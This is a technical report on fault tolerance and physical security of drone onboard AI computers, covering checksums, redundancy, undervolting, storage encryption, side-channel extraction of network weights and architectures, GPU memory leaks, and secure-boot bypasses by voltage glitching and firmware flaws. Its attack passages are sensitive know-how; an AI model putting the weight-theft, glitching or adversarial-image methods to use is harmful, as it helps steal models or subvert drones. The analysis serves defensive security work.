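In one study, checksums added 6% to 23% to the running time on GPUs, compared with 100% for running everything twice. The checks can reportedly catch every transient error that would corrupt a convolution's output. They do not cover non-linear steps such as ReLU. GPU software often merges these steps with the convolution to save time, which makes the checksum harder to insert.

For a planner that takes 10 milliseconds, an extra 23% is 2.3 milliseconds, which would lower the safe speed of the example drone with a 10-metre camera range by about 0.01 m/s. Slower systems have less room for added delay. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) warns that checksums may break the time limits of chips that combine an FPGA with a processor. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies checksums only to selected layers of language models, because these models already spend much of their time waiting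 for memory and checksums add to that traffic.

A checksum can detect smaller errors in integer arithmetic than in floating-point arithmetic. With integers, the two sums being compared must match exactly, provided the program stores them in enough bits. Floating-point arithmetic rounds every result, so the sums differ slightly even on a chip with no fault, and the check must ignore small differences.

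Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, tested a checksum on a data-centre GPU using bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. With its threshold set for about one false alarm per million multiplications, the checksum caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips in the exponent and none of 600 flips in the three lowest fraction bits. Most of the low-order flips would do little harm, but the 96 missed exponent flips could be harmful.

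Khosla also cites a test on 15 data-centre computers known to produce wrong results. A floating-point checksum detected no errors on 14 of them, apparently because the real errors were small compared with the other numbers in the matrix. Drones that run 8-bit integer networks avoid this problem.

### Restarts and health monitors

A watchdog timer triggers a restart unless a working program keeps resetting it. In their beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a software watchdog to restart the program and a hardware watchdog to cut the computer's power when its operating system stopped responding. The proton test by Memon and colleagues showed that restarting the program is often not enough, so both kinds are necessary.

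A watchdog misses wrong answers that arrive on time, and it can be slow to restore the system. The timer has to run out before the restart begins, and a companion computer running Linux may need tens of seconds to boot. At 5 m/s, a drone would fly 100 metres in 20 seconds, so the flight controller has to make it hover or land in the meantime. Software that reads the GPU's error reports could start the recovery sooner, unless the whole system has crashed.

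Many chips also contain temperature and voltage sensors, as well as test circuits that the maker uses in the factory. In *Holistic IJTAG-based External and Internal Fault Monitoring in UAVs*, Ahmed and Jenihhin (2023) turned their earlier idea of self-monitoring into a design. It uses IJTAG, a standard for reaching test circuits inside a chip, to read both the chip's own sensors and an external motion sensor.

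The monitor alerted the processor three clock cycles after the chip's temperature passed a threshold. It took 16 cycles to find the source of a single fault and 30 to find the sources of two. At 200 MHz, 30 cycles take 0.15 microseconds.

These timings come from a simulation of a design for a Zynq-7020, and they apply only to alarms that a simple threshold can trigger. A flipped weight changes neither the temperature nor the voltage, so this monitor would not detect it. The alarm can also make the processor stop its current work, but a drone in flight would need a safer response. The monitor would be more useful as an early warning of overheating or ageing.

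### What protection does to the flight

Running all its software twice to catch errors would double the example drone's reaction time from half a second to one second. With a camera range of 10 metres, its safe speed would then fall from 7.8 to 6.2 m/s. If it kept flying at 7.8 m/s, it would hit the wall at about 6 m/s, even without a hardware fault.

Running software twice lowers a drone's safe speed more when the software is slow to begin with. For a planner that takes 10 milliseconds, the reduction is only about 0.05 m/s, though running it twice also uses more energy.

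Wan and colleagues proposed giving each stage of the software only as much protection as it needs, which they call vulnerability-adaptive protection (VAP). In their simulated drone, building the map and checking for collisions took 79% of the computing time, and a fault in any one of these stages caused at most 3.6% of missions to fail. Planning and control, the more fragile stages, took only 183 milliseconds per cycle.

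VAP therefore checks the slow, error-tolerant stages with software that looks for sudden jumps in their outputs, and repeats a calculation only if its result looks wrong. For planning and control, it runs two copies on separate processor cores and compares their outputs. It also keeps recent messages between programs, so that a faulty program can repeat its work before passing on a bad result.

VAP does not use the software check for planning and control because it raises too many false alarms there. When a vehicle has to swerve, the correct command changes so suddenly that it looks like an error. On the drone, applying the check to every stage increased planning time from 182 to 493 milliseconds. In a similar test with self-driving software, false alarms caused 97.3% of the cases in which the check failed to protect one of the final control steps.

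The table compares VAP with methods that protect every stage in the same way:

| Protection | Delay (ms) | Speed (m/s) | Energy per mission (kJ) | Failed missions after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 871 | 2.79 | 60.1 | 12.2% |
| Software check on every stage | 1,201 | 2.51 | 66.8 | 6.4% |
| Running everything twice | 1,924 | 2.14 | 78.3 | 3.0% |
| Three computers | 871 | 2.74 | 63.1 | 0% |
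| Two computers with saved states | 3,458 | 1.75 | 96.8 | 0% |
| VAP | 897 | 2.77 | 60.5 | 0% |

VAP prevented every failure while adding 26 milliseconds of delay and using less than 1% more energy. In the self-driving software, it cut the share of faults that reached the final output from 46.5% to zero and raised the delay from 164 to 173 milliseconds.

The flight figures in the table are less reliable than they look. Every flight time that Wan and colleagues list equals 300 metres divided by the speed, so the times appear to be calculated rather than measured. The listed speed of 1.75 m/s for two computers with saved states is also too high. With a delay of 3.458 seconds, the drone would cover six metres before reacting, but its camera has a range of only 4.5 metres. It could not safely fly faster than 1.3 m/s, however hard it braked. This protection, the slowest in the table, is therefore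 even worse than the table shows.

The table probably also understates how much using three computers slows a drone. In the table, two extra Jetson TX2 modules lower the speed by only 2%, while the model by Krishnan and colleagues predicted that one extra TX2 would slow another drone by a third. Part of the difference may be that extra weight reduces speed less on a drone with slow software. With a camera range of 4.5 metres, lowering the braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² reduces the safe speed by about 5% if the drone reacts in 0.871 seconds, and by about 10% if it reacts in 0.1 seconds. Extra computers would therefore slow a drone with a fast modern planner by a larger percentage.

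VAP also depends on conditions that many drones don't meet. Wan and colleagues assumed error-corrected memory and tested conventional software, in which planning is a small separate program that is easy to duplicate. There is no such program if one large neural network turns an image directly into a command. The designer could still duplicate the network's last layer, which is small and was the most sensitive to faults in the simulated flights with learned navigation.

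### Running a chip below its normal voltage

Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy, but below a certain level, Vmin, memory cells start to fail. The same cells fail every time, so repeating a calculation gives the same wrong answer. Several bits in one word may also be wrong, more than ordinary error correction can repair.

*BERRY* trains a navigation network to work despite these errors. Each training step computes two adjustments to the weights, one normally and one with random bits flipped, and applies both. Without bit errors, an ordinary network and a BERRY network both completed about 88% of simulated flights. With one bit in a thousand wrong, the ordinary network completed 69.2% and the BERRY network 84.4%.

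The best result was a 15.6% saving in flight energy on a simulated Crazyflie, with the chip running at 0.77 times Vmin instead of 1 volt. The processor used 3.43 times less energy, and the drone could complete 18.5% more missions per battery charge. However, 1 volt is well above Vmin, and at Vmin the memory already works without errors and no special training is necessary. Compared with running at Vmin, the lower voltage reduced flight energy by 11% and allowed 12% more missions.

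Lowering the voltage further cancels the savings. The network makes more mistakes, so the drone takes detours and fails more often. The drone completed 10% fewer missions per charge at 0.73 times Vmin than at 1 volt, and 55% fewer at 0.64 times Vmin. The lowest useful voltage was higher among dense obstacles than in open surroundings.

Most of the gain comes from reducing the drone's weight. The processor used only 6.5% of the Crazyflie's power, so making it 3.43 times more efficient directly saves less than 5% of the drone's power. The simulation assumes that a cooler chip can have a smaller heatsink. Lowering the voltage from 1.28 to 0.79 times Vmin cut the heatsink from 3.26 to 1.22 grams, on a drone that weighs 27 grams. This let the drone accelerate harder and raised its safe speed from 4.91 to 5.43 m/s.

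The assumption that a lower-power processor saves heatsink weight may not hold. By BERRY's figures, the simulated drone used about 7.8 watts on average, so the processor drew about half a watt. Chips that draw so little often have no heatsink, which leaves no weight to save. On the DJI Tello, a larger drone whose processor used 2.8% of the power, the energy saving for the same network fell to 9.9%.

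Training on the drone itself lets the network adapt to the faulty cells of its own chip. On the Tello, this allowed a voltage of 0.70 times Vmin and saved about 10 joules more per mission than ordinary BERRY training. But the extra training used about 2,700 joules, so the drone would need roughly 260 missions to recover that energy.

BERRY placed errors only in the network's weights and intermediate results, so the control circuits and the program would still need a reliable voltage. A drone maker would therefore need a chip that can lower the voltage of some of its memory separately.

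### What current chips provide

Most of the studies above assume error-corrected memory, but the main memory of the Orin NX on the racing drone and the forest drone has no error correction. Periodically checking the stored weights against a known checksum would be a simple way to find lasting errors, and reloading the weights would repair them.

Hari and colleagues, who work for a company that makes processors, acknowledge that error correction and parity checks in a processor's main on-chip memories are typically not enough to meet the car industry's stricter safety levels, because faults also occur in the circuits that calculate.

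Some drone-class chips can run processor cores in lockstep, meaning that two cores run the same instructions and the hardware compares their results. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Orin chips for self-driving cars support this, and Arm designed the Cortex-A78AE cores in the Orin NX to be able to do it. A drone maker would still have to check whether the module's supplied software allows it. Pairing all eight cores would leave the computing power of four.

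CPU lockstep could protect the planning and control programs that run on the CPU, which are the ones VAP duplicates. It would not check a neural network that runs on the GPU. Similarly, the Zynq UltraScale+ has two small processor cores that can run in lockstep, but they could not check the network in the proton test because it ran in the FPGA.

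## Can the model or its data be read out of the onboard computer?

Someone who recovers a lost drone may be able to read its neural network, maps and recordings, and protection against hardware faults does not prevent this. If the storage is unencrypted, they can copy the files, as investigators in Ukraine reportedly did in 2026. If it is encrypted, the chip's electromagnetic emissions can still reveal parts of the network, though this takes far more work. Researchers have done it with drone-class chips on laboratory benches, but nobody appears to have tried it on a complete drone.

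### Files without encryption

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists found NVIDIA Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes an August *New York Times* investigation of the strike.

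Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city had no encryption. Experts could therefore view the terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course. The experts also examined the module's code, which they said showed what kinds of targets its developers had trained it to recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones had no encryption either.

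These findings come from officials on one side of a war. The officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, each containing a Jetson module, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

The code's list of target types shows what the software could recognise, but not which object it had selected when the drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) overstates the evidence when it calls the code "proof of what the hardware was doing". The article says only that the target was "most likely" the station's propane tanks. A log of what the software detected during the flight would be stronger evidence.

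The case still shows how little work it takes to read unencrypted storage. A network's weights usually sit in the same storage as its code, so anyone who can read the code can also copy the weights. On a civilian drone, that storage may also hold inspection footage, flight logs with the operator's home location, and passwords for the operator's servers.

### Where the key is kept

Storage encryption scrambles the files with a secret key, usually 128 or 256 bits long. Without the key the contents look random, and trying every key would take longer than the age of the universe. Encryption barely affects flight performance, because the computer decrypts the weights only once, when it loads the network into memory, and each image then takes as long to process as before.

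The hard part is storing the encryption key. A drone has to start without anyone at a keyboard, so it can't rely on a typed password as a laptop can. If the key is in an ordinary file on the same storage as the encrypted data, a thief can copy both.

The encryption key is safer inside the processor, for example in tiny fuses that the drone maker sets once and that only a dedicated security circuit can read. A thief who removes the storage chip then gets nothing useful. But if the thief switches on the intact drone, it will unlock its own storage. The files are then only as safe as the running software, so storage encryption needs secure boot to keep unapproved software from starting. Each drone should also have its own key, since one successful break-in would expose every drone if the whole fleet shared a key.

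Another option is to send the key to the drone just before launch and hold it only in memory that loses its contents without power. Once a crashed drone loses power, nobody can decrypt its storage, even by repairing the drone and switching it on.

However, the companion computer also loses the key if it has to cut its power in flight, as it may after a radiation error. The operator would then have to resend the key by radio before the computer could reload its network. As a compromise, the flight controller could keep a copy in its memory, because it stays on while the companion computer restarts.

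Encrypted storage doesn't protect the decrypted copy of the model or its data in main memory. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, so an attacker may be able to read them in a "cold boot" attack. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier attack of this kind that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in accelerator. The usual defence is main memory encryption, which NVIDIA lists as a feature of the Orin NX.

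Encryption also hides evidence from investigators. If the Molniya's developers had encrypted its storage properly, the Ukrainian experts would probably have found a camera and a Jetson module but no target list. After a civilian accident, investigators would need the drone maker to supply the key or to have stored the flight logs separately, where investigators could read them.

### How emissions reveal a weight

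A processor has to decrypt a weight before it can multiply by it, so encrypting storage and memory doesn't protect the weight during the calculation. When bits inside a chip switch between 0 and 1, small currents flow and produce a weak electromagnetic field. The field's strength depends slightly on the values being processed. In one common model, it grows with the number of 1s in a value, and in another, with the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one.

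A neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs. The chip can't do this in a single step, so it builds a series of partial sums:

*s*₁ = *w*₁*x*₁

*s*₂ = *s*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

*s*₃ = *s*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

and so on, where each *w* is a weight and each *x* an input. Each partial sum adds only one unknown weight to the one before. An attacker who knows the inputs can work out *w*₁ first, then *w*₂, and continue down the list.

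Suppose *w*₁ is either 3 or 5, and the attacker measures the chip with the inputs 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 9 and 15, or 1001 and 1111 in binary, which contain two and four 1s. If the weight is 5, the products are 15 and 25, or 1111 and 11001, which contain four and three 1s. A stronger signal for input 5 than for input 3 therefore suggests a weight of 3, and a weaker one suggests a weight of 5.

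Noise hides these differences in any single measurement, so the attacker repeats the measurement with hundreds of thousands of different inputs and predicts the signal for every possible weight. The right weight is the one whose predicted signals correlate best with the measurements.

The attack is feasible because it recovers the weights one at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so finding four weights separately takes about a thousand guesses. If the chip leaked only the combined effect of all four, there would be 4.3 billion combinations to try.

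Researchers developed this method in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. A neural network is a much larger target, because even a long key has only a few thousand bits, while a small vision network has millions of weights.

### Weights from two Jetson modules

Earlier attacks of this kind had recovered weights from microcontrollers and FPGAs. GPUs are harder to attack because they run thousands of threads in parallel, with timing that varies from one run to the next. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. They attacked an image classifier, EfficientNet-B0, on two NVIDIA modules, the Jetson Nano and the Orin Nano. The Jetson Nano is an old design, but the Orin Nano has the same generation of GPU as the Orin NX on the racing drone and the forest drone.

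| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The attack assumes that the attacker already knows the network's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers). The attacker must also be able to open the device, remove its heatsink and measure it for as long as they like, and must have an identical module to practise on. They need to know the inputs and, for most layers with 8-bit weights, to choose them. A competitor or a government with a captured drone could meet most of these conditions, provided the drone still starts and runs its network. A drone that lost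 its key when the power went off would be unable to run its network afterwards, so storing the key this way also protects against this attack.

Collecting the measurements is not the main obstacle, because a drone's camera pipeline running at 30 images a second would process 3 million images in about 28 hours, and the same measurements can be reused for every weight in the layer. Running more work in parallel also offers little protection. When Horvath and colleagues made the Orin Nano process 16 images at once, the thread count rose from 512 to 7,232, but the measurements needed per weight rose only from about 300,000 to at most 500,000.

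The calculation takes much longer. At five minutes per weight, a network with a million 8-bit weights would take one computer five million minutes, or about 9.5 years. The work is easy to split up, so 100 computers could finish it in five weeks. If a suitable computer cost 30 cents an hour to rent, for example, the total would be about $25,000. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters, which would take one computer about 50 years.

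These totals assume that every weight is as easy to recover as those in the first layer, which is too optimistic. The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in one instruction, so a partial sum normally depends on four new weights. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in the first layer by using a network whose input had only one channel, like a black-and-white image. Colour images have three channels, so each group of three weights would have 16.8 million possible combinations.

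In deeper layers, an attacker would have to test all 4.3 billion combinations for each group of four weights. The Jetson Nano attack tested about 35,000 possible values per weight in six minutes. At that rate, recovering one group would take roughly 500 days, and recovering a million weights would take more than 300,000 years.

An attacker can go back to attacking one weight at a time by setting three of the four inputs to zero, since a weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the sum. This worked on a separate one-layer network, where the researchers set the inputs directly. In a deeper layer, the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the attacker would need to find images that make the right ones zero. ReLU makes this easier because it already produces many zeros. It is still unknown whether the approach works in practice for deeper layers.

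The 16-bit format on the older module doesn't have this problem, because each partial sum contains only one new weight. So storing weights in 8 bits also makes them harder to steal on this GPU.

Horvath and colleagues conclude that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. That is plausible for 16-bit weights, but for 8-bit weights it depends on first solving the problem of the deeper layers. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but this advice is of little use once a drone has come down on someone else's land.

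### Recovering the architecture

An attacker needs to know the model's architecture before trying to extract its weights, but the architecture is often easier to learn. Many developers start from a published design, and different designs produce visibly different emissions.

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, who also developed BarraCUDA, recorded 15 well-known image networks running on a Jetson Nano. They trained a small neural network to tell the recordings apart, then tested it on versions with different weights. It identified the right design from a single recording 99% of the time. Some designs looked alike in the recordings but took different amounts of time to run, and three sizes of the DenseNet family could be told apart only by duration.

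The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers ran the GPU at 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its top speed, and used the same module for training and testing. The method also works only for designs the attacker has recorded in advance, so it would fail on a custom network like the one on the racing drone.

TPUXtract removes that last limitation for Google's Edge TPU, the two-watt accelerator from the neutron tests. The attacker uses a second, identical chip to recreate the unknown network one layer at a time. A layer can have 5,530 configurations, which differ in properties such as type, size and activation function. The attacker runs each one on the second chip, records the emissions and compares them with a recording from the target. The attacker takes the best match as the first layer, then repeats the process for the second.

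Searching layer by layer takes about 11,000 trials for two layers, whereas trying every pair of configurations would take over 30 million. Each layer takes about three hours, so the networks that Kurian and colleagues tested, with 28 to 242 layers, would take between three and a half days and a month.

Across 18 networks, the attack identified 99.91% of the layer settings correctly. It made no mistakes on 14 of them, and the errors on the others were small, such as taking a layer with 965 neurons for one with 963. The figure leaves out the shortcuts found in many networks, where a layer also receives the output of a much earlier one. The emissions show that two streams join but often not where the second one comes from, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess this correctly.

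The attack recovers the network's layers but not its weights, so the attacker would still have to train the network before it could recognise anything. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, nevertheless describes the attack as having "effectively made a copy of the AI model" with 99.91% accuracy.

Emissions can also reveal what a network is processing. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, reconstructed input images from the emissions of an Edge TPU. This would be a serious problem for a hospital device that handles medical images. It matters less for a drone, because the attacker has to measure the chip while it processes the image. An attacker who measures a stolen drone on a bench can reconstruct only what its camera sees there. The recordings from earlier flights are in storage, where encryption protects them.

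### Making emissions less useful

Metal shielding weakens the emissions, but it adds weight, and an attacker who has the drone can remove it. Other defences change the computation itself. The chip can perform its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight a signal belongs to. It can also use masking, which combines each value with a random number and removes the random part later. Both methods slow the computation, and most versions require changes to the chip or its compiler. Drone makers who buy finished chips cannot make these changes.

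Kurian and colleagues suggest defending against TPUXtract by inserting dummy operations or running unrelated work on the chip at the same time, but they tested neither. A drone whose GPU runs several networks at once would produce some of this noise anyway, although BarraCUDA notes that a large network may fill a small GPU and force other programs to wait.

Members of the TPUXtract team later designed a defence that works on existing Edge TPUs. In *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), they train several versions of a layer at once. Each version has different weights but works with the rest of the network. For each image, the program picks one version at random. Repeated measurements then mix signals from different weights, which makes the weights harder to recover.

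The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between versions of a protected convolutional layer, so it runs them all and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. With three versions of the first two layers of an EfficientNet, the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. The network grew by only 4%, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%.

For the example drone with a 10-metre camera range and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the extra 42 milliseconds would lower the safe speed by about 0.2 m/s. The lower frame rate may matter more. The chip could process 51 images a second before but only 16 afterwards, so it would have to skip almost half the images from a camera that delivers 30 a second.

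The researchers measured the benefit with a standard leak test, which compares emissions for a fixed input with emissions for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. In the EfficientNet, the highest score fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. The score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so an attacker can make up for the reduction by taking more measurements. The first layer would need roughly 12 times as many, and the second roughly four times as many.

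A stronger setting, with eight versions that differ more, brought the scores for most of the second layer of a small digit-reading network below 4.5. That test used 20,000 measurements, compared with 100,000 in the team's other tests of the same network. With the 300,000 that BarraCUDA needed for a typical 8-bit weight, a score of 4.4 would become about 17. The first layer still reached 42 with only 20,000 measurements, because the defence hides weights but not inputs. The defence therefore slows theft but doesn't prevent it, and it cuts the drone's frame rate by two thirds on every flight.

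### Leaks between programs on one GPU

An attacker who can run a program on the drone may not need any measuring equipment. Groups of threads on a GPU share data through a small, fast memory, often called local memory. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits reported that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read whatever the last one had left there.

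Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) lists GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination as affected. Its researchers demonstrated the flaw with a program that listened in on another user's conversation with a language model. It worked even when the two programs ran in separate containers, like the one in the quadcopter experiment. The core of the attack can take fewer than ten lines of code, but the program has to be running on the same machine at the same time, as SecurityWeek reported. The stolen text contained some errors. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, the listening program once produced "Facebook" where the model had written another company's name.

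Trail of Bits did not demonstrate the leak on a drone, and NVIDIA, which makes the Jetson modules, is not among the four companies. The VOXL 2 is built around a Qualcomm chip, so a maker who uses it should check whether the chip's GPU and driver are affected. The risk is greatest on a drone that runs third-party applications alongside its own vision software. The leftover data could include pieces of camera images or the network's intermediate results.

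GPU makers can fix the flaw with updates. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that clears the GPU's registers between programs and stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel. On a drone with two vision networks, the second would then always have to wait for the first, which adds to the reaction time. Programmers can instead make their own GPU code erase its local memory before it finishes, but they have to check that the compiler has not removed the erasing step, since compilers tend to delete instructions whose results nothing uses. This protects only rewritten programs, and the source code needed to rewrite third-party ones may not be available.

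### What a stolen model is worth

The simplest use of a stolen network is to copy it. Training a good one takes a large set of labelled images, specialist staff and days or weeks on expensive computers. The images are probably the most valuable part for a drone company, because anyone can download a standard object detector, but few have thousands of hours of labelled flight video. A competitor with the complete set of weights benefits from that video without paying to record it.

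A partial set is much less useful. The first layer of an image network usually detects simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, which look similar in most networks, so the 316 values from the Orin Nano would be almost useless to a competitor.

The second use of a stolen model is to find its weaknesses. With the exact weights, an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, and use this to design an image for which the network gives a wrong output. The attacker can test thousands of these images on a desktop computer without flying the drone, then use only those that work. They still have to get the image in front of the camera, where distance, lighting and the drone's movement make it less effective.

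An attacker can sometimes deceive a network without having its weights. An image designed to deceive one network often fools another that does the same job, particularly if the two are similar. An attacker who knows only the architecture can therefore train a substitute and design images for that. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes an attack that recovered a network's architecture from its emissions and then trained a substitute. It also cites research into how power measurements can make a substitute more useful for deceiving the original. Having a working drone makes this easier, because the attacker can show it images and record how it responds.

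A military drone's list of targets can be more useful to an enemy than the model's weights. If the Ukrainian account is right, the defenders of Zaporizhzhia learned which kinds of objects the drones were looking for and could protect or disguise those objects. The terrain images could also show which area the developers had prepared the drone to cross.

All drones of the same model normally run the same weights, so one captured drone can expose the whole fleet. The maker can retrain the network and send out new weights, but the old network would still be useful to a thief. A competitor could keep using it, and some of the images that fooled it would probably fool its replacement too, especially if the maker had trained both on the same data.

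## Can an attacker change what the chip runs or computes?

An attacker who replaces a drone's software, or changes a few of its neural network's weights, can alter how the drone flies, whereas copying the network does not affect the drone. Researchers have run their own software on drone-class chips and corrupted weights on larger computers. All of these experiments took place on laboratory benches or in simulators, not on flying drones.

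### From the first instruction to the neural network

When a processor powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a short program that the manufacturer built into the silicon. The next program is in a storage chip, where a thief could have replaced it, so the boot ROM checks that program before running it. This check is the first step of secure boot.

The check relies on a digital signature. The drone maker reduces the software to a hash, a number, typically 256 bits long, that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The maker then signs the hash with a private key. The chip holds a fingerprint of the matching public key in its one-time fuses. At start-up, the boot ROM recalculates the hash and uses the public key to test the signature. If the test succeeds, the boot ROM starts the software, which checks the next program in the same way.

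*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes the first steps of the Jetson TX2's start-up. A small separate core runs the boot ROM, which verifies and decrypts a loader that only NVIDIA can change. That loader starts the other cores. On newer modules, the later stages include UEFI firmware, which does the same job as a PC's start-up firmware, then the Linux kernel and a script that unlocks the main storage.

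The chain of signature checks often ends before the neural network loads. The weights are an ordinary file, so the program that loads them has to check a signature on that file too. This adds almost no delay, since hashing a 10-megabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes 10 milliseconds, once per flight.

A signature shows who approved a model, but not whether the model works well. An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw unless the chip records the lowest version number it will accept.

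### Flaws in code that nobody can replace

The boot ROM has to be unchangeable, because otherwise an attacker could replace it along with everything else. This also means the manufacturer can't fix a flaw in chips that have already left the factory. The TX2 is a limited exception because some of its fuses can hold minor corrections to the boot ROM. NVIDIA has published nothing about how this works, so a drone maker can't rely on it.

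Bittner and colleagues attacked the TX2 with a voltage glitch, which doesn't require a programming error. They used a transistor to short the chip's supply voltage to ground for a moment. Circuits need a minimum voltage to finish each step on time, and during the dip the processor may skip an instruction or store a wrong result. A well-timed glitch re-enabled a hidden test program that NVIDIA uses in manufacturing and disables with fuses in finished products. The researchers used this program to run their own code with the highest privileges and to extract the boot ROM and keys that decrypt later boot stages.

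Such a glitch does not have to succeed often if the attacker can repeat it quickly. At 200 attempts a second, a 1% success rate gives two successes a second on average, while at three attempts a second, a 10% success rate gives only about one every three seconds. The effect disappears at the next restart, but Bittner and colleagues explain that a small circuit hidden on the board could repeat the glitch at every restart.

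NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affects the TX2's chip and earlier ones. It told the researchers that all its newer chips in this family contain countermeasures, but the researchers did not test them. The Orin modules on the racing drone and the forest drone use these newer chips.

A boot ROM can also contain a programming error. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) describes an error found in seven Qualcomm chip series, most of them for older phones and modems. It lets an attacker with physical access write any value to any memory address and so bypass the whole boot chain, although the attack is complex. The researchers found it while studying a mode that service centres use to repair devices that won't start. The VOXL 2's chip is not on the published list, but Kaspersky warns that other Qualcomm chips may have the same error.

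### Flaws that an update can fix

Most published weaknesses in how Jetson modules start up are in later boot stages, which NVIDIA can correct. The table lists four that require physical access or affect how the module authenticates its software. The first row draws on the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) and a reply in NVIDIA's developer forum, *Vulnerability(CVE‑2024‑0148) On Jetson Orin NX*, which includes a guess that the flaw affects the whole Orin family. The second comes from AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*. The third combines *CVE-2026-24154*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of flaws (NVD), with a later notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council. The fourth comes from Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published by the security company ONEKEY.

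| Published | Jetson modules | Weakness | Fixed in Jetson Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AGX Orin, probably all Orin | Recovery mode can load untrusted code | 36.4.3 |
| October 2025 | Orin | UEFI firmware authenticates improperly | 35.6.3 |
| March 2026 | Xavier, Orin, Thor | Start-up stage accepts unsafe settings | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 |
| September 2026 | Xavier, Orin, Thor | Start-up script can run an attacker's commands | 35.6.5, 36.5.2, 39.2.1 |

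In the September case, secure boot worked as designed. It accepted a start-up script because NVIDIA had signed it, but the script relied on a settings file that anyone with physical access to the module could change. Kaiser gained full control early in the start-up and obtained the key to the module's encrypted storage. On a captured drone, the same attack would expose the model and recordings even if they were encrypted.

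Kaiser lists all three versions that fixed the March flaw as vulnerable, so a drone maker who installed the March update promptly had to update every drone again six months later. When Kaiser published, NVIDIA had no fix for the 38 branch, which only the newest Thor modules use. Kaiser advises makers who can't update to put a password on the start-up menu and to burn their own key into the fuses instead of relying on the default one.

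NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* describes a separate flaw, from March 2026, that affects modules sharing the same machine identifier. An insecure default at start-up can disclose encrypted data. A maker who prepares one module and copies its storage onto the rest of a fleet could give them all the same identifier without noticing.

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced ten more flaws on November 24, 2026. The worst is in a video library and can let an attacker run code. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10, which is given only to flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password. A remote attacker has little chance to use it on a drone that decodes only its own camera's images, but a better chance on one that receives video from elsewhere.

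Makers can also reduce the amount of start-up code that could contain flaws. *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a product that replaces the whole UEFI stage on Orin modules with a much smaller program. The replacement would remove the firmware behind the first two flaws in the table, but not the start-up script behind the last one.

### What happened to the Mavic Pro

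The best-known physical attack on a commercial drone used electromagnetic pulses. *Drone Security and Fault Injection Attacks* (Gonzalez, 2023) describes how the security company IOActive tested a DJI Mavic Pro, which has signed and encrypted firmware and secure boot. A pulse through a small coil induces currents in the chip below it, which can change a value or an instruction while the processor handles it.

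For the test, IOActive removed the drone's casing, sensors and other attached parts, powered the bare main board from an external supply, and cooled it with a fan to keep it from overheating and restarting. The team chose the Mavic Pro partly because it had publicly known flaws, and used one of them to gain debugging access. It then attacked the chip that runs Android and installs updates. The drone has a separate chip for video and image processing, which the team did not attack.

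IOActive first tried to recover the key that decrypts DJI's firmware from the chip's emissions. This required the chip to decrypt many fake updates, but the chip checks each update's signature first. Pulses got a fake update past that check in fewer than one in 200 attempts. Gonzalez estimates that recovering the key would take hundreds of thousands of recordings. Even 100,000 would need at least 20 million attempts, which would take more than seven months at one a second. IOActive's *Applying Fault Injection to the Firmware Update Process of a Drone* (2023) reports that only tens of thousands of recordings were needed, but that even this made the approach unfeasible.

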